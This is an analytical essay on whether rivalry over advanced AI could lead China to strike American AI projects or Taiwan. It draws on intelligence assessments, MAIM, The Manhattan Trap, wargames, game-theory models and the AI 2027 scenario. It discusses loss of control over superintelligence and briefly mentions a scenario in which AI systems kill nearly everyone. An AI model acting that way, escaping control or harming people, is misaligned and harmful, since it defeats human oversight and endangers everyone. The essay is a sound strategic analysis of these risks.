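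The purges in the Chinese military have made an attack in 2027 less likely. Xi has removed so many senior officers that the Central Military Commission, which used to have seven members, has only two active ones, including Xi himself. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general and one of the few with combat experience. Some of the corruption involved equipment that would matter in a war, including faulty lids on missile silos. Erickson stresses the Pentagon's view that the purges cause trouble now but may leave China with a more capable military. They could also leave Xi with generals who are afraid to tell him that an invasion would fail.

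### What American officials expect

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Annual Threat Assessment* (March 2026) concluded that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification. It said Chinese officials know an invasion would be extremely difficult and carry a high risk of failure, and that Beijing would prefer to get Taiwan without force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) notes that this contradicts a common interpretation of the 2027 goal. Some China specialists rejected the assessment, The Washington Times (2026) reported a few days later.

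The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), published the previous December, describes four options for China: coercion short of war, missile and air strikes, a blockade, and a landing. According to an account of the report in the Taipei Times (2025), Chinese leaders think their forces are improving but are unsure they could take Taiwan while also holding off the United States.

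By the autumn, American officials thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 was increasingly unlikely, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). They said this was mainly because the purges have delayed China's preparations and because Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election, since a new government might be friendlier. One official said there were "way too many pieces that aren't quite in place yet". Trump has also said that Xi told him China would not invade while Trump was president.

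According to an earlier Taipei Times story (2025), the same congressional commission reported warnings from American and Taiwanese officers that China could start a blockade within hours. But the commission saw no sign that an attack was imminent.

None of these accounts gives AI as a reason for the timing. The intelligence agencies list the readiness of China's forces, Taiwan's actions and politics, and whether the United States would intervene. In a separate section on AI, they describe China as America's most capable competitor and say it wants to lead the world by 2030, but they never connect this to the date of an attack. The officials who spoke to Reuters talked about elections, purges and the lessons of Ukraine and Iran. Erickson's long summary of the Pentagon report gives no AI-related reason either.

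This is fairly good evidence that AI is not driving Chinese plans now, but weaker evidence about the early 2030s. The intelligence agencies write mainly about the coming year, and their list was not meant to be complete. They may also share the doubts about superintelligence that Rendall and colleagues expect of policymakers, so they may never have looked for a connection between AI and China's plans.

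### The elections of 2028

Aschenbrenner wrote of an "eerie convergence" of AGI and invasion in 2027. An invasion that year no longer looks very likely, but the two may still coincide at a later date. Taiwan elects a president in January 2028 and the United States elects one that November. If Taiwan's ruling party wins a fourth term, and especially if President Lai Ching-te is re-elected, the officials who spoke to Reuters think Beijing may turn increasingly to force. If the faster version of METR's trend holds, AI would become able to do year-long tasks around the end of 2028.

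A crisis over Taiwan's election could therefore come just as Chinese leaders were growing more worried about American AI. As in Fearon's reading of 1914, that worry might make them less willing to back down. Beijing might then maintain a blockade longer than it otherwise would, partly because each extra month without chips would slow American AI development. This is more plausible than an invasion timed to stop a breakthrough whose date no one could predict, but AI would still have made war more likely.

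## Could an attack stop American AI?

If Taiwan's chip exports stopped, the United States would still have every chip it had already installed. If those were enough for an intelligence explosion, China could stop it only by attacking the American AI projects, or the power and equipment that keep them running. The best-known account of how such attacks might work is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025. They think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace.

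### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state rushes to build superintelligence, its rivals have a reason to disable the project. The state could lose control of the superintelligence, which would endanger every country, or keep control and be able to threaten the survival of all the others.

A rival could try to stop an American AI project in stages. Spies would first find out how close the project was to success. Hackers or insiders might then quietly damage it, for instance by degrading a training run so that engineers wasted weeks on a faulty model. If that failed, the rival could openly attack the data centres or their power plants, first with cyberweapons and finally with missiles or drones.

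A government would have little reason to seek sole control of superintelligence if it expected its rivals to wreck the attempt, so ideally nobody would have to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. They think the AI powers are already approaching something similar, because large AI projects are hard to protect.

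However, MAD threatens to punish an attack after it happens, so when the threat works, neither side fires. Under MAIM, a state must act before a project is finished, and it may have to act again when the next one starts. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assessed the proposal for RAND. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later work by one of the three, calls MAIM "a sort of hyperactive Mutually Assured Destruction". Their main objections are that the United States has hundreds of possible targets, that intelligence on AI is unreliable, that no clear threshold would trigger an attack, and that the threat isn't credible.

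### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use a similar fear to argue against an American race to superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand what is at stake and put their own survival first. They accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, but reason that China would then also understand what an American project would mean. A decisive advantage would have to overcome China's nuclear deterrent, so Beijing would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was complete.

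Attacking the United States could also threaten China's existence. Katzke and Futerman reply that China might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or, at the extreme, small nuclear weapons. They think having non-nuclear options might make an attack more likely, because Beijing would expect a milder response.

They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

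- **China doesn't realise what superintelligence could do.** In that case China isn't racing, and the United States has lost its reason to race.
- **The United States hides its progress.** Katzke and Futerman think the project's energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers would give it away.
- **China thinks it could win.** The race would then have to be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

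Better security would give China more reason to attack, because it could no longer keep up by stealing American models. Locking the project away in one place would also make it easier to destroy.

The answer to the first possibility is the least convincing. American companies would keep building AI for profit even if Chinese leaders had never thought about superintelligence. The third possibility is also close to the situation in late 2026, with the best Chinese models only months behind the public American ones. The trap therefore applies only if Chinese leaders come to believe that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and China also falls too far behind to compete for it.

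Katzke and Futerman don't think a race is inevitable, because both countries would prefer that neither raced. In their illustration, each side scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone scores 2, and the one it leaves behind scores 0. A state then does better to hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This threshold is low because winning the race is worth so little in the example. If racing alone scored 9, the threshold would rise to one in two.

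### Would China know when to attack?

For MAIM to work, both governments need to recognise what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about the point at which AI does AI research without people. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers who criticised MAIM in 2025, doubt that this point is clear enough. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI could take over research gradually, with no single event to mark the change.

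David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, argued in 2025 that the line would need to come earlier. Once AI systems were doing AI research on their own, a rival might not have time to notice, decide what to do and act. But an earlier line would rule out more of companies' ordinary research, so Washington would be less likely to respect it, and Beijing would have to attack on weaker evidence to enforce it.

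Supporters can point out that states have often operated with vague red lines. Nobody defined exactly which Soviet move in Europe would start a nuclear war, and the uncertainty may have made Moscow more careful. Vagueness works less well for a preventive attack, because the attacker has to choose a date.

China could not tell from satellites alone which algorithms an American data centre was running. In another essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney predicts that finding out will become harder once companies keep their best models to themselves for longer. A few well-placed spies could supply much of the missing information.

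IAPS expects China to watch American AI closely and doubts that American companies can keep a determined intelligence service out. But more influential people in China than in America seem sceptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Beijing might therefore disbelieve an accurate report from its spies.

A false alarm is also possible. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 10 per cent chance that a dangerous breakthrough is near. They then see a warning sign that would appear 90 per cent of the time if it were near and 20 per cent of the time if it weren't. They should now put the chance at 33 per cent. A second independent sign of the same quality would raise it to 69 per cent, and a third to 91 per cent. But the signs might not be independent, since three spies could be repeating the same rumour.

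*Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which summarises a RAND paper on preventive action, says uncertainty about AGI can push leaders to act as well as hold them back. Leaders who think they won't get a clear warning may decide to act without one.

### Finding targets that matter

America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or around 2 per cent of the country's output, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. At that rate, destroying a $10 billion campus would wipe out less than six days of spending.

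But some data centres matter more than others. According to *Data Center Warfare*, a 2026 article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, training a leading model can take more than 100,000 specialised chips packed closely together, and a single run may soon need up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. Few sites can supply that, so an attacker who wanted to interrupt the largest training runs might need to hit a dozen campuses rather than hundreds.

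Attacking a concentrated target would be less useful for stopping an intelligence explosion, which is when China would be most frightened. By then, large numbers of AI researchers running as copies of a finished model might be doing much of the work, and companies could spread these copies across ordinary AI data centres.

Several American laboratories are also near the frontier. If Chinese hackers ruined a training run at one of them, the others would carry on, and the best of them might be only weeks behind. China would have to damage all the leading laboratories at about the same time, and a larger operation is more likely to leak or leave evidence.

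Attacking the supply chain that the laboratories share might be easier. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that the supply chain for American AI is highly exposed to spying and sabotage, partly because Chinese factories make key components for data centres. China might tamper with these components before delivery, or stop selling replacements after an attack.

China may also be able to disrupt the power supply to American data centres. In February 2024, American security agencies said that state-backed Chinese hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had broken into energy, water, transport and communications networks. The hackers had kept some of this access for at least five years, apparently so they could cause disruption in a crisis. If China used this access against data centres, it would probably lose it just when it might need it for a war over Taiwan.

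In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. These sites provided ordinary cloud services, and the strikes did not stop American AI laboratories from building better models. Iran was also already under American attack, so it had much less to fear from retaliation than China would in peacetime.

The attacks matter more as a warning about where to build data centers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that where to put advanced AI infrastructure is becoming a strategic choice, and that governments need to decide which equipment and work can go to which countries. If American companies trained their best models in the Gulf, a rival could damage the data centers without attacking American soil. An American president would still be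 angry, but might find it easier to show restraint than after an attack in Virginia.

### How long would recovery take?

Destroying chips would delay American AI less than it might seem, because total computing power grows so quickly. Suppose American AI computing power doubles every eight months, as in the earlier estimate for Taiwan. An attack would destroy part of it, but the factories would keep delivering new chips at the usual rate.

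| Share of computing power destroyed | Time to regain the old level | Delay in reaching the level normally expected after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 months | 0.4 months |
| 50% | 4.7 months | 1.9 months |
| 90% | 7.4 months | 3.2 months |

Even a very successful attack, of a kind no country has ever carried out, might delay American AI by only a few months. China would gain more if it also cut off the supply of new chips, but to do that it would have to attack or blockade Taiwan.

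The delay could be longer, because new chips need data centres to house them. Data centre projects take at least 15 months, and the large transformers that supply them can take two years or more to replace. In 2013, attackers with rifles damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. The electricity company rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but repairs took almost a month. A better-planned attack on several sites could do far more harm.

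A fire in a data centre would not destroy the models unless the company had carelessly kept every copy there. Laboratories save copies of a model as they train it, so they can restart from the last copy on other machines. Their researchers would also still know how to build the model.

Hidden sabotage might delay the Americans longer than an explosion would. If hackers corrupted a three-month training run and nobody noticed until the end, the laboratory would lose all three months and might then waste more time looking for a mistake in its own methods. Engineers test models throughout training, though, and would probably notice serious damage sooner.

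A delay of a few months could still be valuable to China. If AI abilities were doubling every month, a short delay might let Chinese laboratories close much of the gap, provided their own research was speeding up too. The delay might also give the two governments time to talk. China could try to repeat the sabotage, but American security would improve after each attack.

The United States might also respond by expanding its AI effort, as Iraq expanded its nuclear program after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor. After an act of sabotage, an American president could merge the laboratories into a guarded national project, suspend planning rules and give AI first claim on the country's electricity. The attack might then delay American AI by three months but lead to a much larger project.

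### What would the United States do in return?

Even if China did not want a wider war, it could not control how the United States responded. The mildest response would be to sabotage Chinese AI. China would suffer more than the United States if each side destroyed the same amount of the other's computing power. In May 2025, the United States had 75 units of computing power for every 15 in China. At that ratio, losing 10 units would remove about 13 per cent of the American total and about 67 per cent of the Chinese total. Export controls would also make it harder for China to replace what it lost.

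An open attack would be far more dangerous. The Marathon Initiative's *No Sanctuary* (2023) says that China could once attack the American homeland mainly with cyberattacks and long-range nuclear weapons, but that the threat of conventional strikes is growing. A long-range missile with a conventional warhead looks much like a nuclear one until it lands, and American officers would have perhaps half an hour to decide which kind it was.

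Washington has also left open a nuclear response. Its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said that the "extreme circumstances" in which it might use nuclear weapons could include major non-nuclear attacks on civilian infrastructure. A president would be very unlikely to use nuclear weapons over one damaged data centre, but Beijing could not be sure how serious an attack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

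Cyberattacks look safer. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official who wrote CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, suggests that cyber sabotage of AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation, according to *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). Stokes was considering what the United States could do if China were ahead, but the same reasoning applies to China if the United States is ahead. It is less reassuring if hackers cut off power to a city as well as a data centre, and people die.

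The risk of retaliation also weakens MAIM's threat. If American leaders think Beijing would never dare to bomb a data centre, only the threat of less destructive sabotage will deter them, and American AI could recover fastest from that kind of attack.

### When would an attack pay?

A simple sum brings these considerations together. For a Chinese leader, an attack is worth making if

s × q × L > C + e × K

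Here s is the leader's estimate of the chance that the American threat is real, q is the chance that the attack stops it, and L is the loss China would avoid. C is the loss that attacking is certain to cause, e is the chance of escalation to a major war, and K is the loss from that war. Attacking causes C and risks K even if the threat is imaginary.

If L is 100, C is 2, e is 10 per cent and K is 300, a major war would be three times as bad as losing the AI race, and the expected harm from attacking is 32. A leader who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the threat is real and a 20 per cent chance that the attack would work expects a benefit of only 6. If those chances rise to 90 and 50 per cent, the expected benefit is 45, and attacking looks better than waiting.

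None of these numbers is a measurement, but changing them shows what the decision depends on.

| Case | s | q | L | C | e | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful leader, weak attack | 0.3 | 0.2 | 100 | 2 | 10% | 6 | 32 | No |
| Convinced leader, stronger attack | 0.9 | 0.5 | 100 | 2 | 10% | 45 | 32 | Yes |
| Convinced leader, attack that only causes a delay | 0.9 | 0.5 | 20 | 2 | 10% | 9 | 32 | No |
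| Convinced leader, open missile strike | 0.9 | 0.5 | 100 | 2 | 30% | 45 | 92 | No |
| Doubtful leader, covert hack that causes a delay | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20 | 1 | 0.5% | 3 | 2.5 | Barely |

In the case where the stronger attack is worthwhile, a chance of escalation above about 14 per cent or a high enough direct cost would make it no longer worthwhile. If attacking cut China off from American models, chips and trade, C might be 20 instead of 2, and the expected cost would rise to 50.

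An attack would also make sense only if s and q were both high at the same time, which means good evidence of the threat would have to arrive while an attack could still work. That may be rare. Two years before a breakthrough, an attack might have a 50 per cent chance of working, but a leader might see only a 30 per cent chance that the threat was real, for an expected gain of 15. A month before, the leader might be 90 per cent sure but have only a 10 per cent chance of success, for an expected gain of 9. Neither is close to 32.

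The calculation compares attacking only with doing nothing. Even if attacking is the better of those two, stealing the model or building more missiles may be at least as good. Leaders also don't weigh risks this neatly. Japan's leaders in 1941 might have thought q was very low and attacked anyway, because they could not bear the alternative.

### Why the leader may be likelier to attack

In a RAND study, Burdette and Demelash consider both sides of the race. According to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, they identify four things that affect the risk of a preventive attack: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well the available attacks would work, what downsides those attacks would have, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable.

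The first three correspond roughly to terms in the sum. The fourth lowers the cost of escalation, because a war that might have happened anyway is not entirely a cost of attacking. If a Chinese leader thought there was a 50 per cent chance of fighting the United States eventually, only half of e × K would count against an attack, and the expected cost in the basic example would fall from 32 to 17. "Conflict" here also includes excessive demands from a rival that has become stronger, so a leader who expected such demands but not war could be affected in a similar way.

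Burdette and Demelash think the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to come fast and the first country's lead to last. In their view, leaders would attack only if they believed that an irreversible shift was about to leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force could prevent this without causing a general war.

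Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the *Import AI* newsletter, thinks that teaching policymakers how powerful AI may become could help them prepare but could also make them more willing to attack.

Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios for preventive military action and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. But they find that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The study also appeared as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. In that version's abstract, war is still unlikely, but the comparison is between preventive attacks to preserve a monopoly and preventive attacks to stop one. The difference matters because a country could sabotage its rival's AI without starting a war.

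The leader might be more tempted to attack. Before anyone has AGI, a country that is behind has to guess what AGI would do, and it may still hope to catch up. A country that already has AGI knows the technology works and has seen some of its effects. It can also use AGI to find targets, break into networks and defend itself against retaliation. Suppose the leader puts s at 0.9 and q at 0.6, and better defences cut the chance of escalation to 5 per cent. If L, C and K stay the same, it expects to gain 54 from attacking and lose 17.

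However, the leader may have less to lose, because it would still have its own AGI after a rival ended its monopoly. L might therefore be well below 100. In the closest historical case, the United States also let its nuclear monopoly end without attacking the Soviet Union. Burdette and Demelash's finding is therefore best read as a comparison between two unlikely events.

If the United States achieves AGI first, it would be more likely than China to attack. Arguments that AI would push China into an early military move usually assume that China would attack to stop an American breakthrough, but Chinese leaders might worry more about what the United States would do afterward, when China was about to achieve AGI itself.

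### Beijing's fear of being hit first

Stokes's report gives Chinese leaders some reason for that worry. It considers diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures to keep China from reaching AGI first, including preventive strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI. Stokes accepts that the United States is currently months ahead, but thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through its strength in robotics. The United States would then be falling behind, so the strikes would aim to prevent a Chinese monopoly rather than preserve an American one.

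At an online event in September 2026, Stokes said that agencies including the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. They would also have to choose facilities and weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. Stokes prefers to think this through before a crisis. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, called strikes based on how China might or might not use its data centres "the height of recklessness".

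The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) put Hartung's word "reckless" in its headline and accused CNAS of turning an imagined technology into a reason to attack civilian infrastructure. It conceded that a think-tank report is not government policy, but said that discussing such strikes openly poisons the atmosphere. Guancha is a nationalist outlet that welcomes evidence of American aggression, so its anger is a poor guide to what Xi thinks. Chinese officials could still reasonably ask whether the Pentagon had a more detailed, unpublished plan.

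A threat to Chinese data centres would also make China's strategy of following the Americans less safe, because that strategy works only if the United States lets China catch up. If the United States were willing to use force to preserve a monopoly, China would be in most danger when it had almost closed the gap. It would therefore have reason to hide its progress, which would make American intelligence less reliable and a mistaken American attack more likely.

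China could reduce the danger without attacking anyone. It could spread its AI work across more sites, move some of it underground and keep copies of its best models in many places. Chinese companies have already published the weights of some leading models, so no air strike could destroy every copy. Its chips would be harder to protect, because China has fewer of them and cannot easily replace them.

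A strike on the United States would offer much less protection. Destroying American data centres would leave intact the bombers and missiles that could hit Chinese data centres. To prevent an American attack, China would have to disable those forces or the networks that direct them, which would start the war it feared. Its leaders might consider such a pre-emptive attack if they were certain that American missiles were about to launch, but they might mistake an American exercise, or an AI system probing Chinese networks, for the start of a strike.

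## What do exercises, models and forecasts show?

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival's AI project, so researchers have invented such crises and asked people to role-play them. Others have modeled the rivalry with a few equations or written stories about how it might unfold.

### The race game

In *Intelligence Rising*, a game that researchers at Cambridge and Oxford helped develop, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. Each team picks two policies and divides up its research effort without knowing the others' choices, and a facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. Teams can spy, poach engineers, blockade Taiwan or go to war. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming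 or the steam engine did.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played from 2020 to 2024. In "quite a few" of them, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from reaching transformative AI. Either the United States or China could be the attacker, and the attack could be a cyber operation rather than a missile strike. In the paper's example, China and Tencent launch one to halt Alphabet's research or steal it. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games.

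It is hard to say how often the losing side turned to force. Katzke and Futerman say the game "regularly" ends with runners-up in direct military conflict. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), this happens "sometimes". Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no count. The evidence is too weak to support "regularly". The facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from the memories of three people who designed the game, ran it and then wrote about it.

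The rules also make an attack more likely than it would be in real life. All the players know that transformative AI is possible and can see roughly how close it is. This more or less builds in the first three links of the argument for an early move (that the advantage is large, that it comes quickly and that Beijing believes in it) and leaves only the last two open. Military and cyber power also count towards winning. Because the game ends, a team that starts a war on the last turn doesn't have to live with the consequences.

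Even with these rules, the leader's advantage was often not decisive, because several teams tended to reach transformative AI on the final turn. But the pressure to race was very strong. Facilitators almost always offered a team about to deploy it the chance to wait for safety reasons. No team accepted, although many players worked on AI risks or were training to.

Taiwan came up often. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded the island, mainly because of chips, and seized TSMC's factories. This set Western companies back a long way but did not stop AI progress. The game allowed China to restart the captured factories, which it almost certainly could not do in reality.

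### Falling behind, seen from Washington

RAND's Two Moonshots exercise tests American reactions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which players worked out what to recommend to the US president. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then said it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government support.

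Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' beliefs about this advantage also affected how seriously they considered steps that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

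No one in the exercise made decisions for China. But in the first turn the Americans may be about to fall behind, so the exercise roughly tests the argument with the countries swapped. Many of the players' proposals were for building faster, such as by investing more, relaxing energy rules and giving laboratories access to classified data. Some players also wanted to hold back China's programme. The players put a lot of effort into asking whether China's timetable was believable and whether the company really had AGI. If Chinese officials reacted the same way, they would start by questioning the claims and spending more, which is well short of an attack. However, a simulated staff gave the players the options they discussed, and the choice of options must have influenced their answers.

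Two Moonshots belongs to a series of two-hour crisis games. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players a session. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that another game in the series, about a virus designed with AI, had 119 participants in ten sessions, including senior officials, analysts and technical experts. With sessions of that size, the six runs of Two Moonshots would have involved 70 or 80 people. RAND also published Breakwater, a game about instability in the US-China AI rivalry, in April 2026.

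Six runs are too few to estimate how often anything happens. If governments in this kind of crisis resorted to force 40 per cent of the time, all six runs would still pass peacefully about 5 per cent of the time (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). Girven says the goal is preparedness, not prediction, and *Intelligence Rising* is mainly a teaching tool.

The games are still useful. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, argues that a game played only once or twice is valuable largely because it shows how and why people reach their decisions. To find out whether a larger American lead makes a Chinese attack more likely, designers would have to run a game many times, changing only the size of the lead. This is roughly what a September 2026 article in War on the Rocks means by an analytic wargame.

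### Who plays China?

Of the 43 race games, 21 were in Britain, seven were in the United States and eight were online. The rest were in Belgium, Sweden, France and Singapore. Most of the groups were particularly interested in AI, and five of the games were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI.

Participants playing China tended to portray it as steady, careful about AI safety and united. They often planned jointly with the team playing the Chinese company, though nobody had told them to. China might behave that way, but this may also be how educated Westerners imagine an authoritarian state. People who have spent years thinking about superintelligence will probably play a Chinese leader who takes it as seriously as they do, and the evidence on what Xi believes is much weaker than this portrayal implies.

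So the race games are better evidence of what Western AI specialists would do in Beijing's place than of what Beijing would do. Games in which retired Chinese officials or officers played China would be more informative, though Beijing might not let them play frankly in front of foreigners.

### What changes the result in a model?

Game theory avoids the problem of casting, but the modeller has to choose the moves and what each outcome is worth. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating, which means taking less care. One or the other is certain to get AGI first. The first receives A, and the second receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that holds back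 while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, x. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

The RAND paper uses only letters, so the numbers here are illustrative. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25 per cent, a country that accelerates alone expects 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20, or 80, minus the cost c.

| Shared cost of accelerating (c) | Both hold back | Accelerating alone | Holding back alone | Both accelerate |
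|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 each | 70 | 30 | 50 each |
| 30 | 60 each | 50 | 10 | 30 each |

When c is 10, a country does better to accelerate whatever its rival does. It gets 70 rather than 60 if the rival holds back, and 50 rather than 30 if the rival accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. When c is 30, a country whose rival holds back does better to hold back too, because it gets 60 rather than 50. Holding back becomes the better response to such a rival once c exceeds (0.5 − x) × (A − B), which is 20 here.

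Valuing second place more highly has the same effect. If c stays at 10 but both governments would be content as fast followers and think coming second is worth 70 instead of 20, the flip comes at 7.5. The countries can then hold back even though they think AGI is no more dangerous than before.

Trust still matters after the flip, because in this example a country does better by holding back only if the chance that its rival also holds back is greater than 20/c. That threshold is two in three when c is 30 and one in three when c is 60, compared with only one in nine in Katzke and Futerman's illustration. No value of c is high enough to make a country hold back alone, because once its rival accelerates, joining in adds no further danger. This follows from the assumption that one reckless country is as dangerous as two, which Abraham and colleagues list among the assumptions that later work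 could change.

In a second version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and each round also brings ordinary profits from AI. If c is 10, AGI is tempting enough that caution has to bring in more than racing in the meantime. It has to bring in about 1.1 more per round than racing alone would if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, and 10 more if the chance is 50 per cent. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI looks closer, which is also when a country that is behind would be most frightened.

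### Adding an attack

In Abraham and colleagues' model, neither country can attack the other, so the model cannot show whether China would strike. War is only one of the dangers that the term c might include. The two countries are also identical, so the model leaves out the fear of being hopelessly behind.

In the same example, suppose both countries are accelerating, c is 10, and China has only a 10 per cent chance of being first. If first place is worth 100 and second place 20, China expects 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 − 10, or 18. An even race would be worth 50, so an attack with a 50 per cent chance of making the race even would be worth 16 before counting retaliation. If second place were worth 70, the same attack would be worth only 6. A Chinese leader who expected to lose 10 from retaliation would attack in the first case and not in the second. American AI is equally strong in both cases,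 which differ only in how the leader expects the loser to fare.

Root does allow hostile moves. In the simplest version of that model, the economy grows most if the United States and China cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI, repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated rounds is a little surprising, because the threat of future punishment often helps rivals cooperate. Cooperation against proliferation becomes possible only when Root includes the accumulating risks of misuse, uncontrolled AI and the spread of dangerous technology.

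Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Katzke and Futerman agree, but they also show how a frightened government could convince itself to race. In their example, Washington sees a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If it thought the chance of China building one was below 10 per cent, it would stop.

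These disagreements come from the different numbers each writer assumes, which nobody has measured. The models help identify which assumptions affect the result, but they can't establish how likely a war is. A model in which no attack occurs shouldn't reassure anyone that an attack won't happen.

### A story in which China steals instead

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes an imagined AI race between the United States and China month by month. In mid-2026, China's leaders decide they are falling behind and start to gather the country's best AI researchers and chips at a heavily protected site next to a nuclear power station. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American model. The United States responds with cyberattacks, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

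Later that year, American AI is speeding up its own development, and Beijing knows it has far fewer chips. Some Chinese officials want to spread the chips out in case the Americans bomb them, but the leadership rejects the idea because it would cause too much delay. In both of the story's endings, the two countries make a deal and don't go to war with each other, though in one the AI systems behind the deal go on to kill nearly everyone.

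This plot describes in detail a case in which Beijing believes in superintelligence, knows it is losing the race and still prefers theft and a crash programme to an attack. That is fairly close to what Mueller expects of a fast follower under pressure. But the plot is invented, so it is not evidence that China would avoid war.

At the end of 2025, forecasters released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier model had, and in 2026 they brought some of their estimates forward again. If people who study the question full-time can shift their estimates by years within months, a Chinese leader would have trouble picking the right moment for a preventive attack.

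### What do the forecasts leave out?

In a survey that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published in early 2025, 65 per cent of the experts who answered expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50 per cent a year earlier. That figure is the share of experts who expected an attempt, not the chance they gave it. If every expert had put the chance at 55 per cent, all of them could have said yes. American officials have more recently judged an invasion before 2028 unlikely, but the two views don't necessarily conflict, because the survey covers a much longer period.

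The survey question did not mention AI. Nor do the usual questions on forecasting sites and prediction markets, which ask whether China will invade by some date. Their answers can't settle whether AI makes a difference. Suppose forecasters see a 10 per cent chance of a Chinese attack in the next five years and a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion. They might think that the risk of an attack is 10 per cent either way. Or they might think it is 30 per cent with an intelligence explosion and 5 per cent without one. Both views produce the same headline figure:

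0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

Forecasters could give the two probabilities separately, but comparing them could mislead, because a blockade of Taiwan might delay an intelligence explosion by cutting off chips. Attacks would then be more common in futures without an explosion, even if fear of an explosion had caused some of them. It would be better to ask whether China would use force within a year of a public event, such as an American laboratory announcing that its AI now does nearly all of its research.

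Such a question would work for an invasion or a missile strike, which everyone would see, but would work badly for covert sabotage. A forecaster who correctly predicted that China would corrupt an American training run might never learn that it had happened.

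## Could Washington reassure Beijing?

If fear of a much stronger United States could push China into an early move, Washington might try to remove that fear. It would have to make a promise that Chinese leaders would still trust once American power had grown. Patell and Guest propose "restraint", a US commitment not to threaten other countries' survival, even if American AI made that easy.

The promise covers only survival. The United States could keep it and still outgrow China, defend Taiwan and restrict chip exports. Even completely successful reassurance would therefore leave Beijing worried about Taiwan, though it would remove the fear most likely to justify risking a nuclear war.

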